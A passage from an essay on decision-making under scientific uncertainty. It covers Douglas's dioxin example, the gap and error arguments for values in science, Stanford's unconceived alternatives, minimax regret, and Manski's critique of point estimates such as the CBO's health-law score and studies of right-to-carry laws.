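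Douglas argues that pathologists should consider the consequences of error when they classify a borderline growth. Regulations could be too lax if all borderline growths are called benign, and too strict if all are called cancerous. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally reduce the problem. But higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise slides from the high-dose rats, and those slides included most of the borderline cases.

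Even with an agreed count, the study could not show whether there is a safe dose. Many toxicologists assume that every poison is harmless below some threshold. Others compare cancer-causing chemicals to radiation, which can start a tumour by damaging a single cell. Dioxin seems to promote tumours that have already started, so it is unclear which view fits it better.

Each dose group contained 50 female rats. If the lowest dose caused cancer in one extra rat per hundred, researchers would expect only half an extra case in the group, too few to detect. American regulators considered a risk of one in a million acceptable for many carcinogens. Larger studies would help, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

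Douglas offers this in reply to Jeffrey. If values have already influenced how pathologists classified the slides, policymakers cannot substitute their own, because they never learn about those choices.

A planner who uses Manski's method can partly answer this by asking for ranges. If 10 of 50 livers are clearly cancerous and another 6 are borderline, the pathologists can report a cancer rate between 20% and 32% without classifying the borderline cases. The planner can also list both theories about low doses.

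Biddle reads Douglas as concluding that ethical values should lead scientists to adopt the theory that no dose is safe, because mistakenly assuming a safe dose could lead to deaths, while the opposite mistake would slightly reduce profits. A planner who lists both theories can include both harms in the welfare function and may set the same strict limit, without anyone having to claim that no dose is safe. This seems better, because people with other purposes may need to know what the evidence shows. But Douglas's point has some force, because researchers make many small choices in a study and cannot report a range for every one.

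### The gap argument and the error argument

Philosophers often divide the arguments for values in science into two kinds. One is the error argument, which Rudner and Douglas both make. Suppose a doctor suspects that a child with red spots has measles. According to the error argument, how many spots and what other symptoms the doctor needs to see before making the diagnosis depends partly on the harm that a wrong diagnosis would do.

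According to the gap argument, the doctor needs a background assumption about what measles does to the skin to treat red spots as evidence of measles. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1990 that scientists always need such assumptions to connect observations with theories, and that social values can influence which ones they choose. For example, anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution and those who emphasised gathering by women saw the same ancient chipped stones as evidence for different accounts of it.

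Stamenkovic compares the two arguments in detail. The table gives the main differences.

| | Gap argument | Error argument |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | underdetermination | inductive risk |
| Asks | whether the evidence supports a theory | whether the support is strong enough to accept it |
| Where values come in | background assumptions | the costs and benefits of accepting or not accepting |
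| Conclusion | values are unavoidable | scientists have a duty to consider values |

Biddle calls the error argument a special case of the gap argument but does not explain why. ChoGlueck (2018) defends this claim in *The Error Is in the Gap*, arguing that evidence leaves several questions open, including how much evidence is enough. Stamenkovic replies that this reasoning does not establish the claim, because supporting a theory differs from accepting it. He still thinks the claim is defensible, because the threshold for acceptance can be added to a Bayesian account of how evidence supports theories.

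The two arguments also apply at different stages, and this difference matters more to a planner. The error argument applies when researchers decide whether to exclude a theory from the list. Manski's method handles this fairly well, because a planner can use regret to compare the harm from different mistakes. The gap argument applies earlier, when researchers choose the assumptions they use to derive the list. Manski agrees that data alone never yield useful conclusions, but his method does not provide the assumptions.

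On the other hand, his method weakens one argument for filling the gap with values. The philosopher Ronald Giere suggested that scientists should withhold judgement when the evidence is insufficient. Janet Kourany replied that inaction is often not feasible when a question has political consequences. But a planner can act while scientists withhold judgement by choosing a policy that does reasonably well under every theory on the list.

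Longino's remedy for hidden assumptions is criticism from people with different values. ChoGlueck gives an example. Some biologists assumed that female sexuality works like male sexuality, and concluded that female orgasm must have evolved because it increases fertility. In 2005 the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd criticised this reasoning from a feminist perspective, pointing out that they had ignored evidence that women do not reliably have orgasms during intercourse. Researchers later tested for a link between orgasm and fertility and found none. The example is a good reason not to leave the list of credible theories to a small group of like-minded specialists. But Lloyd's values only prompted the criticism, and evidence supported it, so the example doesn't show that values should decide what goes on the list.

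### Opposite rules for the same plants

The regulation of genetically modified crops shows how background assumptions can influence policy. A "stacked" plant is the offspring of two or more genetically modified plants crossed in the ordinary way, such as maize that resists insects and maize that tolerates a weedkiller. Regulators disagree about how to treat a stacked plant whose parents they have already approved. Some treat it like any other hybrid, as regulators in the United States have broadly done. Others, including those in the European Union, treat it as a new genetically modified plant that needs its own safety assessment.

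Fredrik Andersen and Elena Rocca argued in a 2020 article, *Underdetermination and evidence-based policy*, that decades of evidence about genetically modified plants had been the basis for both kinds of rule. In 2017 they had analysed eight papers defending one rule or the other and found that each needed an extra premise to reach its conclusion. Someone who thinks that genes mostly do the same thing in any plant will expect two safe parents to have safe offspring, while someone who thinks a gene's effects depend on the whole organism will want to test the offspring.

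Andersen and Rocca suggest that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, regulators should choose between them by examining their background assumptions. This would at least make people state their assumptions. But biologists may disagree about which assumption is better, and Manski would then presumably list both and compare the consequences of each rule. With ten approved plants there are 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, so testing them all could be very expensive. But if regulators do not ask for tests, they may never discover that a particular combination is harmful.

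### Can scientific advice avoid value judgements?

Many philosophers still defend value-free advice, at least as an ideal. Sandra Mitchell objected in 2004 that Douglas confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. She argued that scientists can judge theories by accuracy, scope and simplicity, and leave moral and political values to policy makers. Biddle replies that these criteria often conflict, so scientists still have to decide how much weight to give each.

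Gregor Betz made a different defence in 2013. He argued that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by hedging their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. Rather than call a low dose of dioxin safe, they could report that a study of 50 rats found no effect but would probably have missed a small one. They could report this without weighing lives against profits.

Betz's proposal fits partial identification well. In the earlier example of missing test scores, the health service could report its range without assuming anything about the missing patients. If every range were as informative as that one, his defence would largely succeed. But Manski and Pepper's weakest assumptions about the death penalty gave a range too wide to be of much use to a legislature. To narrow it, researchers have to add assumptions that reasonable people can doubt, and decide how much doubt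 to tolerate.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers also have practical reasons for making value judgements, because they must report their results in a particular form. In the climate panel's reports, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "more likely than not" means above 50%. Scientists who think the probability is between 60% and 70% have to choose one, though "likely" may overstate their confidence and "more likely than not" may understate it. It seems reasonable for them to ask which misunderstanding would do more harm.

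Steele also uses a distinction between private and public decisions to revive Rudner's argument that reporting a probability involves a value judgement. This seems to improve the argument, because scientists may have a degree of belief without deciding anything, but they have to decide what to publish in an official report, and other people will act on it.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, respond to Brian MacGillivray's defense of value-free risk assessment. They accept that his criticisms succeed against some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle. For example, mathematics alone cannot show how much certainty to give up for a narrower range.

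Hedging therefore reduces the number of value judgements scientists have to make, but does not eliminate them. It is still worthwhile because a planner who reads "between 20% and 32%, depending on six borderline slides" rather than "26%" can see what the pathologists left open.

### Matching the list to the stakes

Perhaps the most promising proposal is that researchers should not choose a single width at all. The decision theorist Brian Hill published a version of this idea, known as the confidence approach, in 2013. It has four steps:

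1. Researchers provide several sets of probabilities, each inside the next. They have little confidence that the smallest set is adequate, and more confidence in the larger ones.
2. The planner works out how much is at stake in the decision.
3. The planner decides how much confidence a decision with those stakes requires, and uses the smallest set that provides it.
4. The planner applies a decision rule, such as maxmin expected utility, to that set.

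Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill proposed in 2017 that policy makers could use the climate panel's reports in this way. The panel often gives a range of probabilities with a level of confidence that reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In 2021 Joe Roussos, Bradley and Roman Frigg adapted the approach to collections of models, using hurricane insurance as their example.

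In an invented example, researchers have medium confidence that the yearly chance of a hurricane destroying a house is between 0.2% and 0.3%, and high confidence that it is between 0.1% and 0.5%. An insurer covering one house worth $300,000 might consider medium confidence sufficient. It would charge 0.3% of the house's value, or $900 a year, to cover the highest expected loss in that range. If losses on a billion dollars' worth of houses could ruin an insurer, it might require high confidence and so charge 0.5%, or $5 million a year instead of $3 million.

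The same idea works with lists of theories. In the pollution example, suppose researchers have medium confidence that either the harmless or the moderate theory is true, and high confidence that one of the three theories is true. A small town faces the costs in the table in millions of dollars, while the national government faces them in billions. If the town requires only medium confidence and the government requires high confidence, the town uses the list of two theories and waits, while the government uses all three and acts. The relative costs are the same for both, so their choices differ only because the government requires more confidence.

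This improves on Manski's division of labour, because researchers no longer have to guess how cautious society wants to be. They report how well the evidence supports each list, and the planner chooses between the lists. It also helps with a problem Jeffrey raised in 1956. He thought minimax rules were too cautious for general use but right in some conditions, and complained that nobody had explained which ones. On the confidence approach, the planner considers more pessimistic possibilities as the stakes rise. The doctor and the vet can use the same report on the polio vaccine, with the doctor relying on a wider range.

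The approach still leaves researchers with some value judgements, because they have to decide what counts as medium or high confidence. The planner should measure the stakes with the widest list, even if a narrower one is enough for the decision itself. With the short list, the most anyone can lose by waiting instead of acting is 1, so the decision looks unimportant and the short list looks good enough. The possible loss of 10 appears only with the long list.

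When many people make small decisions about the same danger, their losses can add up to a large one. Suppose each of a thousand towns faces the costs in the table, in millions of dollars. Each town considers its own decision minor, so it uses the short list and waits. If the severe theory is true, the towns together lose 10 billion dollars more than if they had acted, the same loss that would have persuaded a national government to act. The towns would do better to measure the stakes for all of them together, or to let the national government decide which list they should use.

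## What if the true theory is not on the list?

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill warned against treating a hypothesis as probably true merely because it accounts for everything we have observed. He reasoned that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes do this equally well, and that there may be many more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Manski quotes the warning at the start of his 2026 paper, but his method covers only "known unknowns", the states that a planner can list.

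*Uncertainty for uncertain decision makers* (Ongaro, 2022) ranks five grades of uncertainty by severity. The mildest is risk, where people know the probabilities, and the most severe is unawareness, where they do not know that an event is possible. Maximin and minimax regret deal with unknown probabilities, but neither was designed for cases where the true theory is not on the list.

### Darwin's missing alternative

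The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that there are usually serious theories scientists haven't thought of. Scientists often accept an explanation after ruling out the others they can think of, which works only if the right one was among those they considered. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination, he writes that the evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics in its day also supported the theories of Descartes, Newton and modern physicists, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that today's scientists probably haven't thought of some theories that the present evidence supports just as well as their own.

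His most detailed cases come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these circulate, collect in the reproductive cells and direct the growth of the offspring. The theory, pangenesis, explained why children resemble their parents, why some traits skip generations, and how animals could pass on characteristics acquired during their lives, as Darwin believed they did.

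In Darwin's theory of heredity, the parent's body produces the child's features, whereas in modern genetics the same inherited material shapes both bodies. Darwin failed to see that a theory of the second kind was a serious rival to his own, even after Francis Galton presented one. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* concludes that the case gives impressive support to Stanford's argument.

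Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, agree that Darwin overlooked the alternative but point out that his fellow biologists did not accept pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes and the botanist Federico Delpino complained that Darwin had no independent evidence that gemmules existed or could do what he claimed. They would accept the theory as a provisional guess at most. Twentieth-century geneticists met this standard of evidence by tracing inherited differences to chromosomes, and biochemists later traced them to nucleic acids.

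A planner can ask whether anyone has shown independently that a supposed cause exists and can produce the effect. A theory that passes this test deserves more trust than one accepted only because its rivals were ruled out. But other causes may also be at work, so the list of theories may still be incomplete.

### How often are lists incomplete?

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that Stanford's evidence is about individual scientists. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) explains that Stanford's main examples are three biologists who worked within a period of about 25 years, and that the scientific community found what they had missed fairly soon afterwards. On this argument, today's much larger community should find more. Stanford answers that there may be no clear limit to the number of serious possibilities, so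 finding more of them need not bring scientists close to a complete list.

Ruhmkorff objects that this doesn't follow from the historical cases. People may be bad at noticing tigers, but that doesn't show that there is always a tiger nearby. Stanford's sample also contains only theories that scientists later abandoned for new ones, so each must have had a missing rival. To estimate how often lists are incomplete, we would also have to count the present theories with no serious unknown rivals, and nobody can yet say which those are.

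Other critics see little new in the argument. *What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty 2007) and *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* (Devitt 2009) both connect it with the older "pessimistic induction", the argument that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Chakravartty calls Stanford's version a red herring, because a good answer to the old argument would also answer the new one. One popular answer is that later theories keep the parts of earlier theories that made them successful. Stanford objects that we can identify those parts only with hindsight. Devitt usually answers the pessimistic induction by arguing that scientific methods have improved.

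Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, argues that to answer Stanford, critics would have to show that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives, not just that their theories have improved. But Magnus also thinks Stanford sometimes claims too much. A detective who knows that one of five people in an isolated house committed a murder, and clears four of them, can reasonably accuse the fifth. The problem arises only when scientists reason by elimination without good reason to think they have considered every serious possibility.

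This narrower version seems right, and a planner can check whether it applies to a given list. A list of theories about a disease may well be incomplete if it came from ruling out whatever specialists could think of, but it is complete if the only possibilities are that a gene is present or absent.

Frost-Arnold adds in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* that Stanford cannot support his argument with cases in which scientists had already conceived the theory that later replaced theirs. For a planner, though, wrongly dismissing a known theory can do as much harm as never having thought of it.

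### Can a missing theory matter to policy?

Stanford's main targets are theories on subjects such as what matter is made of, the Earth's distant past and the smallest workings of the body. Many policies would still work if these theories were replaced, just as engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics even though physicists have replaced it.

There is a simple way to see why. Suppose a planner chooses an action whose regret is at most *R* under a listed theory *s*. The true theory *t* is not on the list, but for every available action its welfare differs from that under *s* by at most *ε*. The chosen action can then be at most *ε* worse than expected, and the best action at most *ε* better, so

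regret under *t* ≤ *R* + 2*ε*.

If *R* is 10 points and *ε* is 1, the planner's regret can't exceed 12. A missing theory is therefore dangerous only if it makes a substantially different prediction about at least one available action. Differences about anything else don't affect this limit.

Some missing theories do make such predictions. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs were barely toxic and did not burn, so they reduced all the dangers that people then had in mind. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They were the first to put the relevant chemistry together, and they did not need a new theory of matter to do it.

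So policy makers have to worry about more than failures of fundamental theory. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom sets out similar arguments about models, predictions and even values that nobody has thought of.

### When the guarantee fails

Minimax regret limits a planner's regret only in the states on the list. The table adds an invented third theory, which the doctors have not thought of, to the medical example with the half dose. On this theory, a half dose lets the disease become resistant to the drug.

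| Action | Mostly dormant | Mostly progresses | Unlisted: half dose causes resistance | Largest regret on the list | Largest regret with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 90 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Half dose | 80 | 62 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Full treatment | 65 | 65 | 65 | 25 | 25 |

A planner who knows only the first two theories and must give everyone the same care chooses the half dose, expecting to fall short by at most 10 points. If the third theory is true, the shortfall is 45 points. Had the planner listed all three theories, the half dose would have ranked last instead of first.

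Putting probabilities on the two known theories does not solve the problem. With equal weights, the half dose has an expected score of 71, surveillance 70 and full treatment 65, so a Bayesian planner makes the same mistake. Updating by Bayes' rule cannot correct the mistake later, because a theory that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

A planner who accepted only one of the known theories would have avoided the half dose, but only by luck. If the missing theory were instead that full treatment causes cancer twenty years later, the planner who accepted the progression theory would do worst. A list of two theories is more likely to include the true one than a list of one, but if neither list includes it, the longer list may not lead to a better choice.

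Partial identification can protect better against an unlisted theory when the planner starts from data instead of named theories. The earlier range for the share of patients with low test scores holds whatever caused some scores to be missing, including causes nobody has imagined. Similarly, a planner could allow any average score under surveillance from 0 to 100.

Such wide ranges can change the decision. If surveillance and full treatment are the only options, a planner who considers just the two known theories chooses surveillance. With the full range, surveillance could fall 65 points short and treatment only 35, so the planner treats everyone. The ranges also cover only the outcome the planner measures. For example, perfect records of poisonings and fires would not have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

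### Models with the same blind spot

Planners often judge how uncertain a forecast is by how much the models disagree. This fails if the models share a mistake. In 1984 the US National Research Council expected CFCs to reduce the world's ozone by 2% to 4% in the long run. The next year, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had already fallen by about a third. The models of the time covered reactions between gases but left out the reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that much of the damage depended on.

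A simple calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose each of 20 models has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and all of them share another error, with a standard deviation of 0.8°C. Someone who looks only at the differences between the models sees the first kind of error, and would calculate that their average has a standard error of

0.5/√20 = 0.11°C.

The real figure is

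√(0.8² + 0.5²/20) = 0.81°C,

about seven times as large. Adding more models of the same kind would make the first number smaller but hardly change the second. Climate models share their basic physics, so the range of their forecasts is not a range of everything that could happen.

### Adding "something else" to the list

An obvious fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true, an idea the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed in 1970. The catch-all stops a planner from being certain that the list is complete, but it makes no predictions.

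Suppose a planner gives dormancy and progression a 45% chance each and the catch-all 10%. A new observation had a 2% chance if the first theory is true and a 1% chance if the second is. To update the probabilities, the planner also needs to know how likely the observation was if neither theory is true. If that chance was 1%, the probability of the catch-all falls to about 7%. If it was 50%, the probability rises to about 79%. The philosopher Wesley Salmon considered the problem of finding this chance intractable, because solving it would require predicting the future history of science.

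A catch-all is no easier to use in choosing an action. If the planner assumes that all actions would do equally well under it, the catch-all does not affect the choice. If the planner assumes instead that each action could score anything from 0 to 100, every action has a maximum regret of 100, so minimax regret ranks them equally. A planner who follows minimax regret and can divide the patients would split them equally, whatever the listed theories predicted.

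The catch-all is more useful as a warning. If patients' scores are repeatedly far from what every listed theory predicted, the planner has reason to stop trusting the list and fund a search for new theories.

### Revising beliefs when a new theory appears

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for people who discover a possibility they had not considered. Under "reverse Bayesianism", the discovery should not change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose a planner thinks dormancy has a 40% chance and progression 60%, then learns of a third theory and gives it 25%. The other two fall to 30% and 45%, so progression is still one and a half times as likely as dormancy.

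Philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also change how plausible the old theories are. If doctors realise for the first time that a common virus might reactivate the disease, and they know that most patients carry it, they should probably become more confident of progression relative to dormancy. So the rule is at best a sensible default.

It also applies only after the discovery. In later work, Karni and Vierø let people assign a probability to discovering something they cannot yet describe, and a number for how good or bad it might be. A planner can then be cautious in advance, but has to supply both numbers with almost nothing to base them on.

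### Allowing for errors in every model

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci have proposed a decision rule for planners who suspect that all their models are somewhat wrong. Let *Q* be the set of models, each of which gives probabilities for what may happen. The planner also considers other probability distributions, *p*, but gives less weight to those that are further from every model. In one version, each action's score is

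min over *p* of {expected welfare under *p* + *λ* × [min over *q* in *Q* of *D*(*p*, *q*)]},

where *D* is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The smaller *λ* is, the less the planner trusts the models. As *λ* increases without limit, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility over the models alone.

Suppose a flood would cost a town $100 million and a wall that would prevent it costs $3 million. One model gives a 1% chance of a flood and another gives 2%. The highest expected loss is $2 million, so a planner who trusts the models does not build the wall. With *λ* = 100, the rule instead values the danger at

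100 × log(0.98 + 0.02*e*) = 3.4,

or $3.4 million, and the town builds. The planner is in effect guarding against a 5.3% chance of a flood. With *λ* = 200 the figure is only $2.6 million and the town does not build, so the decision depends on a number that is hard to justify.

This rule is useful when the models include the right dangers but get their probabilities wrong, since it can give those dangers more weight. It can't add a danger the models leave out, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that allows an event the models give zero probability. If both models ruled out floods, no value of *λ* would make the planner consider them.

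### Searching for ways a policy could fail

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a different approach in 2003. Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast:

1. Analysts simulate the policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
2. They use statistical methods to find the conditions that the failures have in common.
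3. They look for changes that would make the policy work in those conditions, and compare what the changes cost.
4. Policy makers decide whether the conditions are plausible enough to justify that cost.

Lempert and David Groves used this method with a water agency in southern California. They found that its long-term plan would become very expensive if the region became much drier, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could then look for ways to adapt, such as saving more water, without first agreeing on how likely that combination was.

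The method can uncover dangerous combinations of familiar problems, which people easily overlook. It does less well with unfamiliar problems, because a computer can vary only the factors that somebody has put into the model. Simulating CFCs in a thousand kitchens would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer. Still, asking "How could this plan fail?" may prompt specialists to think of new theories, especially if the analysts include people from other fields. The method does not usually produce a single best policy, so officials still have to decide how much to spend on protection.

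### Keeping options open

A planner can also choose policies that are easy to stop or change. This requires no description of the missing theory, but it can conflict with dominance, which otherwise seems the safest principle in decision theory.

It can be reasonable to choose an action that is worse under every theory on the list. Suppose doctors can deliver a drug by a daily pill or a permanent implant. The implant scores one point more under every listed theory, because patients sometimes forget their pills, so it dominates the pill. But if the drug causes a harm that nobody foresaw, patients can stop taking the pill. If this would make the pill 49 points better than the implant, the pill has the higher expected score as long as the chance of such harm is above 2%.

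The governments that limited CFCs followed a similar strategy. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and provided for regular reviews of the evidence. In 1990, with much better evidence, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

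Flexibility has limits, because people may not know in advance which actions they can undo. In the 1930s, switching to CFCs must have looked easy to reverse, since manufacturers could go back to ammonia. But CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. Delay can also be irreversible. A planner who puts off treating a progressive disease to learn more may find that treatment no longer works.

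## Do policy makers gain from a range of answers?

A planner who keeps several theories under consideration will often have to report a range, such as a saving of between $50 billion and $200 billion, but many politicians don't want one. In a story that may not be true, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson answered, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." In 1988, the economist Jerry Hausman likewise told Manski, "You can't give the client a bound."

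### One number for a health law

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact policy predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how much each bill before the US Congress would cost. In March 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The reform changed how millions of people bought insurance and how doctors got paid, but the CBO gave no margin of error in its 25-page letter. It gave only a broad range for the following decade, although the first decade was uncertain too.

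Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, removed what he called gimmicks from the calculation and announced that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion. He gave no margin of error either.

The economist Alan Auerbach wrote in 1996 that an honest estimate of a tax change could often be twice or half the published one. That range would put the health law's saving between $69 billion and $276 billion, so the law would still reduce deficits. The CBO and Holtz-Eakin differed by $700 billion because they made different assumptions, and this gap was large enough to change whether the law would reduce or increase deficits. A margin of error that left out the disputed assumptions would have missed the uncertainty that mattered most to Congress.

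Manski suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, plus a single number if the budget rules require one. Holtz-Eakin told him that Congress would be highly displeased. Other critics point out that Congress is a group of rivals, and better information does not always lead rivals to a better result. Manski accepts this, but sees no reason to think false precision generally works better. In Britain, the Bank of England has published inflation forecasts as a fan of possible paths since 1996, and ministries must give upper and lower estimates of a bill's costs and benefits. The British practice shows that a government can work with ranges, but not that ranges improve its laws.

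### Six kinds of incredible certitude

Manski distinguishes six practices:

- Conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true, although it may not be. Newspapers treated the $138 billion figure in this way.
- Dueling certitudes, which Manski also found in the two climate reports, are contradictory predictions like those of the CBO and Holtz-Eakin.
- Conflating science and advocacy means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance. Manski accuses Milton Friedman of this in his 1955 case for school vouchers, which cited no evidence about pupils' results and left defenders of public schools to prove him wrong.
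- Wishful extrapolation means using untenable assumptions to apply findings to a new situation. A regulator does this by assuming, without good reason, that a two-year trial with volunteers shows how a drug will affect ordinary patients over several decades.
- Illogical certitude comes from an error in reasoning. For example, some people have concluded that policy can do little about a trait because it is largely hereditary. But poor eyesight can be hereditary, and glasses still correct it.
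- Media overreach is premature or exaggerated reporting of research.

Such certainty can lead a government to choose the wrong policy. A government that thinks it already knows the answer also has no reason to pay for more research or to hedge.

It can also leave politicians with a study for each side. In 1994, researchers at RAND estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1% would cost $783 million if the government fought production abroad, but only $34 million if it paid for treatment. Three years later, the Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of intercepting drugs near their source at a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The White House drug policy director cited the first study in Congress, and the chairman of a House subcommittee cited the second. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski found that neither study provided a usable estimate. The committee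 was probably right, but its finding left Congress with no number to use.

### What did gun permits do to crime in Virginia?

A right-to-carry law requires officials to let most adults carry a concealed gun if they meet basic conditions. Supporters expect the law to deter criminals, while opponents expect more arguments to end in shootings. Economists have disagreed about its effect since 1997, when John Lott and David Mustard concluded that such laws reduce violent crime. *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime* reports that estimates of the effect vary substantially with the modelling assumptions.

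Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, compared Virginia, which adopted such a law, with Maryland and Illinois, which at the time had none. In round numbers, Virginia's murder rate rose from 8 per 100,000 people in 1988 to 9 in 1990, while Maryland's rose from 10 to 12. If Virginia's law took effect between those years, as many researchers assume, three simple comparisons give three different effects:

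- Virginia's rate was 1 higher than before.
- It was 3 lower than Maryland's.
- It rose by 1 less than Maryland's did.

As in the death penalty study, each comparison is right only if a strict assumption holds. The National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) warns against the first comparison because the economy and the level of policing may change at the same time as the law.

Manski and Pepper replace these strict assumptions with looser ones, which they call bounded-variation assumptions. Let *c* be the murder rate that Virginia would have had in 1990 without the law, so that the law's effect is 9 − *c*. A researcher assumes that *c* is within a chosen limit of some observed rate, rather than equal to it.

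| Assumption about Virginia without the law | Effect of the law on murders per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Its rate would be within *a* of its own 1988 rate | 1 − *a* to 1 + *a* |
| Its rate would be within *b* of Maryland's 1990 rate | −3 − *b* to −3 + *b* |
| Its change since 1988 would be within *d* of Maryland's | −1 − *d* to −1 + *d* |

With a limit of zero, each row gives one of the three simple estimates. Larger limits are more credible but less informative. If *a* is 2, the effect is between −1 and +3. If *b* is 3, it is between −6 and 0. Someone who accepts both assumptions can conclude that the effect is between −1 and 0, so the law did not increase murder. But if *b* is 4 instead, the combined range is −1 to +1, and the law may have increased or decreased murder. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

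(These limits are only for illustration. A researcher could choose real ones by looking at how much the states' crime rates differed, and how much they moved, before the law.)

Under the assumptions that Manski and Pepper thought worth considering, right-to-carry laws increased some crimes and reduced others, and for some crimes the effect changed over time. A legislator could conclude that neither "more guns, less crime" nor its opposite is a safe summary. They could also ask anyone with a confident estimate how similar the states would have to be for that estimate to hold.

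But a legislator could not tell from the results whether the law was good on balance. If a law prevents some crimes and causes others, somebody has to decide how many burglaries are as bad as one murder. The results for Virginia also don't show what the same law would do in another state.

More recent studies, which use more years of data, mostly conclude that these laws increase violent crime. In 2019 John Donohue and his colleagues estimated that ten years after a state adopted one, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than it would have been without the law. They compared each state with a weighted mixture of other states, chosen to match its earlier crime rates. A legislator who finds that comparison credible has good reason to oppose the law, even though weaker assumptions would not settle whether it increases crime.

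The question for American legislators has also changed, and is now often whether to require a permit at all. The Manhattan Institute's *More Guns, More Crime?* explains that in 2022 the Supreme Court struck down New York's rule that applicants must show a special need, and that more than 20 states had stopped requiring permits. A comparison of Virginia with Maryland around 1990 cannot answer that question directly.

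### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Cochran gave up on worst-case calculations in 1977 because the ranges they produced seemed too wide to be useful, but whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. In the earlier example of missing test scores, between 48% and 68% of patients had low scores. If the health service would hire more therapists whenever the figure was above 40%, it could hire them without tracing the missing patients. If its threshold was 60%, it could not decide from the range alone.

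A range of answers can show policy makers which assumption to investigate, even if it doesn't settle the question. In 1998 Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin asked whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend after a sentence in a residential facility. Without assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the records revealed little about this. If judges already gave each offender the sentence most likely to prevent another crime, the records suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending. If judges confined only the offenders they considered high-risk, the records suggested that confining everyone would reduce it. Utah could therefore learn more about the effect of confinement by finding out how its judges choose sentences.

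A wide range does not by itself favour the status quo. Minimax regret treats the existing policy like any other option, and picks a new policy if it could do more good than harm. (Maximin often does keep the existing policy, and so do conventional hypothesis tests, but that comes from the rule and not from the range.)

Still, Cochran had a point, because the ends of a very wide range may reflect little more than the researcher's starting assumptions. In the death penalty study, with only the 1977 records and an upper limit of 35 on unobserved homicide rates, the range was −19.8 to +15.2. Under minimax regret, someone who cared only about the homicide rate and had to choose one law for the whole country would adopt the death penalty, because 19.8 is more than 15.2. If the upper limit were 15, the range would be −5.8 to +9.2 and the same person would reject it. A planner should not rely on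 a recommendation that depends so heavily on an arbitrary limit.

### A precise answer about fewer people

Many economists deal with wide ranges by asking a narrower question. Suppose a government sends a randomly chosen half of unemployed people a letter offering training. Of those who get a letter, 70% enrol, compared with 20% of the others. If the letter never discourages anyone from enrolling, 50% of people enrol only if they receive one. Econometricians call these people compliers.

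Suppose also that people who were sent a letter later score 4 points higher, on average, on a 100-point scale of job success. If the letter affects scores only by getting people to enrol, the compliers account for the whole gap. Training must therefore raise their scores by an average of 4/0.5 = 8 points. This is a local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect of a treatment on the people whose treatment the instrumental variable changes. Here the instrumental variable is the letter. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced the idea in 1994.

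The LATE leaves out the other half of the population. Suppose the 20% who enrol anyway score 60 with training, and the 30% who never enrol score 50 without it. Nobody knows how either group would have done otherwise, so training could change the first group's average by anything from −40 to +60 and the second group's by −50 to +50. The average effect on everyone is then between

4 + 0.2 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−50) = −19

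and

4 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 31.

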